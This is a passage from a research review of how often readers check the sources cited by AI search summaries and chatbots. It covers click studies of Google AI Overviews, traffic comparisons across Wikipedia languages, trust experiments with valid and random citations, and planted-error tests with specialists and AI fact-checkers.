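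Readers can have checked at most 27% of Overviews by opening a page from the results, because that is the share of searches with an Overview that led to any outside website. They can have checked at most about 3% by clicking a citation. Some clicks on ordinary results may also have been checks, since Overviews often cite the same sites. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) examined 387,171 results pages with Overviews and found that the Overview cited 44% of the sites in the top ten results.

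Readers could also have checked the summaries by searching again in different words. If that were common, people without Overviews should have searched less. They averaged 5 fewer searches over the two weeks than the ordinary group, which averaged 98, but the margin of error is about 17 searches in either direction, too wide to detect a modest habit of second searches.

### Google's claim that the remaining clicks are better

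Liz Reid has said that Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and soon leaves it. If so, the additional clicks in the group without Overviews should include many of these.

The June revision compared the two groups on three measures, as Southern describes. In both groups, about four in ten same-tab clicks ended with a return to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further action. Time spent on the site did not differ measurably between the groups.

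The bounce rate provides a check on Google's claim. Hiding the Overview added 25 clicks per 100 searches to the existing 37. If half of the added clicks had been bounces, the bounce rate in that group would have risen from 18% to about 31%. It didn't change, so Overviews seem to remove ordinary visits as well as bounces.

Google may be measuring something else. Sen acknowledged in the Seufert interview that the extension could not track whether visitors bought anything. The test also compares all clicks to outside sites, most of them on ordinary results, so visits from citations could be unusually valuable without changing the average much.

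None of the three measures shows whether a reader checked a source. Someone who opens a source to confirm a date may find it and return in eight seconds, which the extension would record as a bounce.

### Satisfaction, and errors that nobody seems to have minded

After the two weeks, participants rated their overall satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things. Both groups rated all three at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal cautioned in the same interview that people may forget a small convenience by the time they take a survey.

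The ratings bear on whether readers check sources, though the researchers do not discuss this. A typical person in the ordinary group saw around 40 Overviews during the study (42% of 98 searches). Xu and colleagues found roughly one clear contradiction of a source for every three Overviews on trending searches. At that rate, the person would have met about a dozen. Yet this group rated the quality of Google's information no lower, and trusted AI-generated information no less, than people who had seen no Overviews. If readers had regularly caught these errors, their ratings would probably have been lower. But they may have caught a few and thought them trivial, and Overviews on everyday searches may contain fewer errors than those on trending ones.

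### The AI Mode group and a second experiment

The results for the third group are much weaker evidence. Many of its members uninstalled the extension early, even though this cost them a bonus payment. Others installed tools that bring back a plain list of links by adding a code to each Google search. The researchers counted a person's first such search as the end of their participation.

This dropout means the groups are no longer comparable, even though they were randomly assigned. The people who stayed in the AI Mode group were probably those who minded it least, and they may seldom click links anyway. In the April draft, the group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the ordinary group across all searches. The dropout may have exaggerated this gap, while the counting rule narrows it, because the researchers treated a whole AI Mode conversation as one search and credited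 it with every click. Satisfaction was more than a point lower than in the ordinary group, and would probably have been lower still if the people who left had answered. Agarwal and Sen call the AI Mode results exploratory.

Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a similar experiment with 1,100 people in August 2026. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research*. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10-point rise across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's April draft. The results differ more on AI Mode, which lowered the share by 18.8 points in the newer experiment and by 10 in the older one. In the newer experiment, AI Mode also reduced people's trust in the information they found on Google and led more of them to use rival search engines.

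### English Wikipedia compared with other languages

Both experiments observed paid volunteers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses a weaker design but covers far more people. Google made Overviews standard in search in the United States in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. If Overviews keep people away from Wikipedia, visits from search engines should have fallen more for English articles than for the same articles in German or French.

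The published averages are enough to follow the calculation. For 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, monthly search visits per article changed as follows:

- English: from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards, a ratio of 0.843.
- German: from 624 to 557, a ratio of 0.892.

English traffic fell by about 5.5% relative to German traffic (0.843 / 0.892 = 0.945), or 5.45% before rounding. Relative to French traffic, it fell by 4.82%. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia per month.

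This is much smaller than the 40% cut in the experiments, which applies only to searches that show an Overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits fell by about 14% (5.45 / 0.40). A 40% cut on searches with an Overview would produce that drop if about a third of their searches showed one. A third may be high for 2024, though Overviews are more common on factual questions.

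The calculation depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved in parallel. If Americans took to chatbots faster than Germans did in 2024, some of the 5.45% fall is due to ChatGPT. The researchers found that their result holds if the trends diverged after May by up to 40% of their largest change before May (35% for French), which is not a wide margin. The estimate also varies with the comparison language. Against Japanese articles, over a shorter period, the fall was 16.5%. Google disputes the use of search referrals as the measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

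### A site that withdrew from Google's AI features

Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to withdraw from Google's AI features without losing its place in ordinary search. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, withdrew its own site from 1 to 29 September. Liu reports that the site's appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. The firm estimated from the change in its traffic that those features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. Southern adds that the site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks during the withdrawal.

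The Zyppy result comes from one site over one month, with no comparison site to show what September would have looked like otherwise. The site's visitors are also likely to study search results for a living, and they still saw Overviews, which cited other sites. The 21% therefore estimates what a site gains from being cited. It does not measure how readers behave when there is no AI summary, or how many of them opened Zyppy's pages to check a summary.

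Larger tests of this kind may not come soon, because hardly any other sites seem to have opted out of AI Overviews. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that had already blocked AI companies from collecting their text, and so had more reason than most to opt out. A week after the option opened, Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them.

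## Laboratory experiments on citations, checking and trust

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can ask readers what they thought of an answer, which click records don't show. They can also change the citations while leaving the text alone. Two such experiments were run in March and April 2024, and their results seem to conflict on whether bad citations reduce readers' trust in an answer.

### Trust as the absence of monitoring

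*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that people who trust someone don't monitor them. Applied to AI answers, the idea predicts that readers who trust an answer will check its citations less often. It also predicts that citations will raise trust even when nobody opens them, because being able to check is itself reassuring. If both predictions are right, citations discourage some checking by raising trust.

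To test this, the team recruited 303 people through Prolific. Each typed ten questions of their own into a website, read ChatGPT's answers, which were cut to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, shown only as numbers in brackets. Some people got valid citations, while others got random ones, which were web addresses found for earlier participants' questions.

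Calling these sources "valid" is generous, because nobody tested whether they supported the statements in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT wrote the answers without them, and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages relevant to each answer, so the pages were probably on the right subject.

The website recorded a check when a participant rested the mouse on a citation number, which made the web address appear. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least once. Seeing an address is much less thorough than comparing the page with the statement, and some of these mouse movements were probably accidental. Participants had to move the mouse to a link before clicking it, so they opened a source for at most 9.8% of these answers.

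Citations raised trust. Answers without citations averaged 7.73 for trust, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations is small enough to be due to chance.

### Identical answers with good, bad and missing references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) controlled the text more tightly by showing 4,927 American adults the same nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime, with answers collected from Google's AI search two months earlier. One group of 814 people saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw them with clickable ones. Other groups saw different additions, such as coloured highlighting of doubtful statements. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings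 into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

References slightly raised trust (by 0.09 points, about 1.5% of the scale's length) and willingness to share (by 0.12 points, about 2%). In Ding and colleagues' experiment, valid citations added 0.39 points, or about 4% of a longer scale.

The effects are also less certain than the main analysis suggests. In that analysis, the probability of getting them by chance was less than one in a thousand, but nine ratings from one person were counted as if they came from nine people. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, effects as large appeared 3% of the time for trust and 4.4% of the time for sharing.

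In the reference group, the researchers replaced a good reference with a bad one in three of the answers each person saw. The bad link was broken in five of the seven questions used for this test and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad links and willingness to share was 0.01 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

The test supports the claim that an answer loses little or no trust when one of its references is bad. The researchers conclude more broadly that references increase trust even when they are wrong or invented, but the test does not establish whether an answer with only bad references would gain as much trust.

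Google had already made mistakes in the other two answers, so the researchers left them unchanged. The answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article whose title alone, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", could have alerted a reader to the mistake. Yet references clearly raised trust for only three questions, including this one.

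### Why random citations seemed to matter in one experiment only

Ding and colleagues found that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, whereas Li and Aral found almost no difference between good and bad references. Participants in the two studies could see very different information.

In the first experiment, every citation in the random group was unrelated to the answer, and participants could discover this by moving the mouse over any citation number. In the second, they usually had to click the bad link itself. Suppose an answer has three references and people click one of them on every third page, which is probably more often than they do. They would find the bad link on about one in nine of the pages that contain one. Even if each discovery lowered trust by half a point, average trust would fall by only about 0.05 points, and the experiment could not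 reliably have detected so small a drop.

This explains why Li and Aral might have missed a reaction to bad links, but their result for random citations is hard to explain. A random citation looked just like a valid one unless participants hovered over it to see the address, and they did that for about a tenth of the answers. Each look would have to have lowered an answer's score by about 2.7 points to bring the average of all answers down by 0.27. The random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, so without the check they would have averaged about 10.3, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

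The team tested whether seeing one irrelevant citation made people distrust later answers. Ratings did not change significantly between the three questions before a check and the three after it, even among people given random citations.

Some of the 0.27 difference is probably due to chance. The random group had 87 people and the valid group had 110, and some people give higher ratings than others. If people's average ratings typically differ by about 1.5 points, two groups of this size will often differ by 0.2 through chance alone. The regression behind the published result doesn't account for this, because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

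The same regression weakens the paper's headline claim that even random citations raise trust. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by only 0.13 points, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

The findings of the two experiments can both be correct, because most readers didn't look at the citations, and only those who did could react to a bad one.

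### Did references make people look harder?

Some evidence suggests that readers do pay attention to references. Li and Aral also recorded time and clicks on each page. People shown references spent 5.9 seconds longer per page than people without them, an increase of more than a tenth over the typical time of a little over 50 seconds. They also clicked 0.33 more times per page, or about once more every three pages.

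The software counted every click on the page, including those on the six rating scales, not just clicks on sources. The typical total was between eight and nine. If all the extra clicks went to references, people opened roughly one source for every three answers, far more often than in everyday search. But another group was given a short introduction to Google's AI search and then saw exactly the same pages as the group without references, yet clicked 0.44 times less per page. If an introduction or chance can change the count that much, the 0.33 extra clicks per page aren't firm evidence that anyone opened a source.

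The extra time is easier to believe. The reference group spent longer on the first three questions, but the differences in time and clicks then faded. People may have tried the links out of curiosity and then lost interest.

If people looked most carefully at the first answer, they should have been most likely to notice a bad reference there. Li and Aral tested this by comparing people whose first answer contained a bad reference with people whose first answer did not. The two groups' trust in that answer differed by 0.03 points and their trust across all nine answers by 0.02, again no more than chance would produce. People may have spent the extra seconds reading the names of the sources, but these results show no sign that anyone noticed the bad reference.

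### Doubt before checking, or after it?

In Ding and colleagues' data, people checked more often when they gave lower trust ratings, as expected if trust means not monitoring. Each additional point of trust went with 0.058 fewer checks per answer. That number is hard to interpret because the team describes the variable as yes or no, but in the same regression citations raise it by 0.42, which is hardly possible if people checked only 9.8% of the cited answers. The team probably counted repeated mouse movements over the same answer.

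At least three stories fit the correlation:

- A reader doubts an answer and therefore looks at its source.
- A reader looks at the source, finds something odd and then trusts the answer less.
- Some people are sceptical in general. They give low ratings and inspect links whatever the answer contains.

Participants rated their trust after they had the chance to check, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing ratings before and after a check gives some evidence against the second explanation, since looking at an irrelevant address did not lower trust in later answers. But the comparison rests on at most 193 checks and leaves out any effect on trust in the answer being checked.

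The researchers assigned the number of citations at random, which allows another test of whether checking lowers trust. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 shown one. The five-citation group trusted its answers just as much as the one-citation group. This is only weak evidence that checking creates little doubt, because people checked very few answers. Even if each check had lowered trust by a whole point, the five-citation group's average would have changed by only about 0.1. It is also easier to move the mouse over a row of five numbers by accident than over a single number.

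Li and Aral's data only partly fit the theory. People who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, by 1.1 seconds for each point of trust, but clicked slightly more often. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in both time and clicks.

The highlighting in the same experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Marking doubtful statements in orange lowered trust by 0.16 points. People who saw the highlighting spent 5.1 seconds less on each page than people who saw plain text, whereas they should have spent longer if doubt leads to closer monitoring. However, their answers had no references, so they had nothing to check within the page.

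To separate the first explanation from the second, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to open a source, then compare their trust with everyone else's. Neither experiment did this, so the correlation can't show that readers save their checks for the answers that deserve suspicion. Readers who rarely check would need to be selective in this way to catch many errors.

### Students who had to judge accuracy

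Participants in both experiments rated their trust but were not asked to find out whether an answer was true. Ouyang and Narechania came closer to asking that in a small test alongside their comparison of nine AI systems. They asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from each system and evaluate their accuracy. The instructions did not mention references, so any checking of them was the students' own idea.

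ChatGPT's references had the highest hover rate, about 22%, and the highest click rate, about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references the researchers had scored as poor, such as Qwen.

With 12 students, the differences between systems mean little. The rates are also ambiguous, because the researchers do not specify whether the rates are shares of answers or of references. If students clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. If they clicked on 12% of all references, they were fairly diligent, opening about one source per answer, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 9.5 references.

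Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap" because people were highly satisfied but did little checking. Whether there is such a gap depends on how many of the answers were wrong, which they did not measure. A student who already knows why leaves change colour in autumn can judge an answer about it without any reference. But the test suggests that people who have to judge accuracy don't automatically turn to the sources. They seem to rely on whether the answer sounds plausible.

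### Previews, footers and sidebars

People might check more if the sources were easier to see. Two later experiments tested this with the same chatbot and nearly the same displays. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025), 394 Americans had to question the chatbot at least four times about a controversial topic, such as universal healthcare, and then write a short essay. The 372 participants in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) had a stricter task. They first had to watch a video on how to use and verify the sources, and their essays had to cite at least four.

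Both experiments compared four displays. Each display could show a card for every source, with its title, website and a short extract. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Display | Times the mouse rested on a card (first experiment) | Sources opened (second experiment) | Seconds spent reading them (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden behind a button | 3.8 | 4.5 | 69 |
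| Card that appears when the mouse rests on a citation | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| List below each answer | 26.7 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar next to the text | 24.0 | 2.6 | 52 |

All figures are averages per person for the whole session. Cards that were always visible drew about five times as much mouse movement as the others. Part of this difference must come from the layout, since people move the mouse across a screen full of cards whether or not they read them.

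The visible cards did not produce a matching rise in clicks. In the first experiment, people opened an average of 0.85 sources each with the hidden list, the highest rate, and 0.32 with the pop-up card, the lowest. Most people opened none. Readers seem to treat a preview as a substitute for the page when it is easy to reach.

The second experiment shows how much the task matters. The rate was about five times as high as in the first experiment for the hidden list, and about four times as high for pop-up cards. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, so other differences may have contributed, but the video and the requirement to cite are the obvious explanation.

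Even so, people cited sources that they had not read. Those with pop-up cards had to cite at least four sources but opened only 1.2 on average. Across the four displays, people spent between 23 and 69 seconds on source pages, or roughly 2% to 5% of a typical 23-minute session.

Neither experiment found that the display made much difference to trust. In the first, a group that saw no sources rated the answers about as credible as the other groups did. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because groups of about 80 people are too small to detect an effect as slight as theirs. In the second, an AI model graded essays for critical thinking. Essays written with a sidebar scored higher when the chatbot supplied many citations, but the sidebar seemed to make essays slightly worse when there were few.

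### What the eyes show

Eye tracking measures attention better than mouse tracking does, because people can read a source's name without pointing at it. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 36 people in Melbourne looked as they used copies of Google results pages for ten everyday tasks. Participants looked at the AI Overview for an average of 27 seconds per page and at the ordinary results for 15 seconds, although the ordinary results took up 2.7 times as much space.

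The researchers had removed the links from Google's Overviews because they interfered with the equipment, so the study can't show whether people look at citations. Four participants gave the lack of sources as a reason for distrust, but the experiment itself had caused that lack.

It does show that people spend part of their time on the results below the Overview. Eight of the 33 people who answered questions about trust raised the need to check AI summaries, and some described comparing the Overview with the ordinary results. One person who trusted the AI said, "I do double-check with the traditional search results". These 15 seconds may therefore include some checking without a click on a citation, since a reader can see that a result's short extract contradicts the Overview without opening the page. On tasks that required understanding a topic rather than looking up a fact, people spent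 18.5 seconds on the ordinary results and 25.9 on the Overview, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk ran a commercial usability study that kept the links in Google's AI Overviews. They followed 70 people through eight search tasks, according to PPC Land's *Most users only read top third of Google AI Overviews* (2025). Half of the participants scrolled through no more than 30% of an Overview, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. On desktop computers, 7.4% of participants clicked a citation, compared with 19% on phones, which is at most 13 of the 70 people.

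These percentages are shares of people, whereas the much lower 1% in Pew Research Center's browsing data is a share of visits. If each person who clicked did so once in eight tasks, the rate per search was about 1% on desktops and 2% on phones.

### What paid participants can show

These experiments are good at comparing displays because they assign participants at random. If two groups see the same text and only one sees references, a difference in trust must come from the references or from chance. The experiments are less good at measuring how often people check sources, because that depends heavily on what the researchers ask them to do.

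| Experiment | Task | Sources opened per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Ask ten questions and rate the answers | Not recorded; the mouse touched a citation in 10 |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judge the accuracy of answers | At most 12, if the rate is per answer |
| He and Liu, first experiment | Question a chatbot and write an essay | 7 to 18 |
| He and Liu, second experiment | The same, and cite four sources | 25 to 93 |

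Paid participants may check sources more than people do at home, especially when the task directs them to the sources. The highest checking rates in the table come from people who had watched a video about verifying sources and had to cite some to finish the task.

Participants also have less reason to check, because they lose nothing if the answer is wrong. Ding and colleagues paid two dollars for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and a participant who spent another ten minutes reading sources would have earned no more. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has far more to lose from a wrong answer. The choice of questions may also reduce checking. Li and Aral chose public issues on which many people already hold an opinion. Ding and colleagues let people ask whatever they liked, but a person who has to invent ten questions in a row may well ask some they already know the answer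 to.

A single session also can't show how checking changes over months of use. Li and Aral saw interest in the references fade within nine questions, while Ding and colleagues found no decline in checking across ten. Both studies ran when AI answers in search were still new to many people, and about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used a search engine that produced them. People who now read such answers every day may have learned to be more careful or stopped noticing the links.

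The trust ratings also don't show whether references misled readers, because higher trust is a mistake only when the answer is wrong. If most of the answers were accurate, readers who trusted them a little more because of a reference may have formed more accurate beliefs.

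## Tests with known errors: what readers and experts catch

In a known-error test, the researchers know which statements are false and count how many of them participants reject. Most of these tests show people the statement directly and ask for a decision, so they are mainly evidence about the last two factors in the survival formula: whether a check exposes the error and whether the reader then acts.

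### Wrong answers with good sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether sources help ordinary readers reject wrong answers. In August 2024 they gave 308 American adults eight yes/no or either/or questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered each one correctly. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

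The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer, probably a better chance than with many of the citations that audits have found in real products.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% | 21.8% |
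| Sources only | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Most AI products give both an explanation and sources, so the last row is the closest to everyday use. People accepted 77% of the wrong answers in that format, compared with 83% when the explanation came without sources, so the sources did help.

The last column shows that little of this rejection came from detecting errors. Someone who rejects answers at random will also reject some wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they rejected wrong answers only 3 percentage points more often than right ones. When they saw only the answer, they rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions on which intuition misleads.

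Kim and colleagues also recorded clicks on sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Overall, participants opened sources for 26% of the answers that had them. They did so about as often for wrong answers (25%, or 154 of 616) as for right ones (27%, or 164 of 616).

Opening a source often didn't help people catch a wrong answer. Those who opened one rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People opened a source for 25% of wrong answers, so they rejected about 9% of all wrong answers after opening a source (0.25 × 0.37). They rejected about twice as many without opening one. The 13-point difference may also overstate how much the sources helped, because people who open them may be more careful in general.

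Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could spot an error without clicking a link. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

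### Wrong answers with no sources

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected in the spring of 2023, when AI search was new to almost everyone. The researchers asked 90 people to choose, from each pair of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5 that showed no links. In the fifth and last comparison, the tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down.

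On this comparison, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, against 47% of the AI users. The 47% were the 24 of 51 AI users who received accurate answers. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. None of the 27 searched again, even though the reported cargo space was abnormally small for a large vehicle, as Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) note in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an earlier version of the paper. Because the group was small, the true share of users who would catch such an error could be as high as about one in ten.

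In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the tool coloured numbers red when the model had low confidence in them. This raised correct choices on the difficult comparison from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when the tool also marked reliable numbers in green. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw plain text. A follow-up was likely to expose the error because the researchers had given the tool correct measurements for every query after the first.

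Li and Aral's participants spent less time on answers with orange highlighting, but they had nothing to look up and no decision to make. People seem to check more when a warning marks a particular number that is easy to recheck. The warning was also unusually reliable, because the researchers designed the task so that the model would make errors where it was uncertain.

### Newer experiments with planted errors

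Few experiments have yet planted errors in a cited text and counted how many ordinary readers notice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies, most of which exposed people to AI mistakes. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. For example, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information in an AI's help with tasks such as summarising an article about sneezing. According to the review, it measured habits such as copying and pasting.

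Other results from 2026 are consistent with the older ones but don't include a catch rate. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered fewer health questions correctly when the AI Overview was wrong, and they visited few pages. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's statements about website visits. Of the 90 participants, those who could hover over a number to see how the chatbot had calculated it gave the false statements lower accuracy ratings than those who saw computer code or no explanation.

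In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting the errors readers catch. They had a model extract facts, such as where a study took place, from three articles about threatened animals and then write plausible false versions of those facts. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's justification of the answer.

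The three paragraphs worked about as well as the full article and took less time. People with the AI explanation were also quick but less likely to detect errors. There was some sign that the explanations did more harm when the answers were complex.

### Specialists and deep research reports

The participants in these experiments knew little about the subject and had little at stake. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested specialists who had a reason to be careful. The specialists were PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the relevant area, in fields such as control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions, and three AI systems produced deep research reports on them. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident verifying. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies that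 there were only five specialists.

For each report, the team selected about 40 statements, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an AI checker had marked as doubtful. The specialists decided whether the scientific literature supported each statement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. This is a broader question than whether the cited paper supports the statement, because that paper can be outdated or disputed. The specialists knew that the set contained hidden test statements and that they had to pass this test to receive full pay.

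There were 143 hidden statements, 23 true and 120 false. For the true ones, the team chose narrow statements with a citation, which a language model and then a person compared with the source. For the false ones, the team altered genuine sentences from the reports. It had first catalogued the mistakes that AI systems make in real reports, and it sorted them by the stage of research at which they arise:

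- Collecting evidence. A report on antibiotic resistance in soil credited one finding to Guo and colleagues and another to Forsberg and colleagues. The team swapped the names.
- Analysing evidence. The same subject supplied an estimate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, which the team changed to one in every 300.
- Generalising from it. A report described perseverance as one of several factors in language learners' listening scores. In the altered version it was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence.

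Afterwards, the team revealed the hidden statements and how it had made them. The specialists then agreed with the official answer in all but one case (99.3%), so they could recognise these errors once someone had pointed them out.

### What 60.8% accuracy means

Without AI help, the specialists correctly judged 87 of 143 hidden statements (60.8%). This score includes their verdicts on true statements, so it is not the share of errors they caught. Someone who called every statement false would have scored 84%.

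The published figures don't separate the two kinds of statement, but they do limit the catch rate:

false statements caught = 87 − true statements judged correctly

If the specialists were right about all 23 true statements, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they were wrong about all 23, they caught 87, or 73%. (The paper also describes the mix as one true statement to four false ones, which would widen the range to between 51% and 76%.)

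The catch rate was probably in the lower half of this range. The true statements were narrow and had a source that confirmed them, so specialists should have accepted most of them. If they accepted 18 of the 23, they caught 69 false statements, or 57%. Even a rate of 73% would not show good judgment, since it would mean that the specialists had rejected every true statement.

The calculation assumes that "contradicted" and "unresolved" both counted as catching a false statement. Huang and colleagues state this rule for the AI checkers they tested, and the two-way answer key implies it for the specialists. If the specialists instead lost credit for calling a false statement unresolved, they noticed more errors than the range suggests. The sample is also small. If the 143 verdicts were independent, the margin of error on 60.8% would be about 8 points either way. It is probably wider, because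 the verdicts came from only five people and covered only 15 reports.

The specialists had to give a verdict on every statement, so they could not miss an error by skipping it. They still missed between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

### Experts who review an AI checker

The specialists then went through three more rounds. In each, an AI checker investigated the same statements and gave a verdict with reasons. When its verdict differed from the current one, the specialist compared the two sets of reasons and decided which was better. The specialists knew that both sides made mistakes, but not how good the checkers were.

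Accuracy on the hidden statements rose with each stronger checker, from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%. The final accuracy corresponds to 130 correct verdicts, so the specialists and the AI together caught at least 107 of the 120 false statements (89%).

A breakdown that matches the first of these rounds shows who contributed what. The counts below come from converting its percentages.

| Before the review | Statements | Correct after the review |
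|---|---|---|
| Specialist and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Specialist wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The AI alone was right about 104 statements and the specialists alone about 87. Together they were right about 115, 11 more than the AI and 28 more than the specialists. The specialists judged disagreements fairly well, settling 51 of the 63 correctly, whereas always siding with the AI would have settled 40 correctly. But reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both sides missed, and none of the 16 shared errors were found.

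The human contribution to the final round is harder to measure. Specialists working with the last checker, which ran on GPT-5, scored 90.9%, while the checker alone scored 87.2% on the full test set. However, the full set includes hundreds of ordinary statements as well as the hidden ones, and its answer key already contained corrections that this checker had proposed.

It is also unclear whether the reviewer has to be human. When Huang and colleagues had one AI checker review another's verdicts, the revised verdicts were more accurate than the originals in every pairing they tried. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining two imperfect searches for evidence. The specialists also reviewed the disputed statements several times, and no comparison group rechecked them without AI, so extra time may explain part of the specialists' improvement.

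When the team recalculated the results as if the specialists had reviewed only a random quarter of the disagreements in each round, final accuracy fell to 76.2%.

AI-generated reasons helped these specialists but made Irons and colleagues' participants worse at finding errors. In the earlier experiment, the researchers had told the model to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong, while the checkers in *DeepFact* searched the literature themselves and could conclude that a statement was false. The specialists also knew the subject and had already committed to a verdict, which may have made them harder to mislead.

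### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The natural errors in these reports look much like the planted ones. One report said that PILLAR, a 2024 trial, had found that 75% of American participants preferred an injectable HIV drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the cited press release did not mention it. In a finance example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a report said that a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the date on the cited government page was 3 November.

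Planted errors are less like an AI system's own mistakes in other respects. A planted error changes one sentence and leaves the rest of the report unchanged, so it may clash with the surrounding text. An AI system may repeat its own mistake throughout a report, so the reader sees no clash. Planted errors would then be easier to catch. But the team wrote its false statements to sound credible, and accidental mistakes may be cruder.

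Omissions are a particular problem for these tests. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made all seven of the missed errors by deleting information. A test in which participants judge one sentence at a time will contain few omissions, although an AI summary that leaves out a crucial exception can mislead as badly as one that gets a number wrong.

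Known-error tests also contain far more errors than most AI texts do. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. In *DeepFact*, about 41% of the statements the specialists judged were unsupported, including 27% of those the team had not falsified. By contrast, clear contradictions made up 2.7% of the claims in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews. Frequent errors give readers a reason to keep looking, which they may stop doing after thirty accurate statements in a row.

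Results for AI checkers suggest that success with planted errors doesn't always carry over to ordinary claims. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), AI auditors found every planted miscitation and overstatement in three repeated runs, with two false alarms. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two automatic checkers to 2,000 ordinary claims from Reddit's AI search. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were found unsupported by both. There was no answer key for these claims, so it is unclear which checker was more accurate.

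### Are specialists an upper bound?

The specialists' 53% to 73% is probably the most that an ordinary reader could achieve on the same reports. An ordinary reader would know less about the subject, would have no reward for finding errors and would not have to judge every statement.

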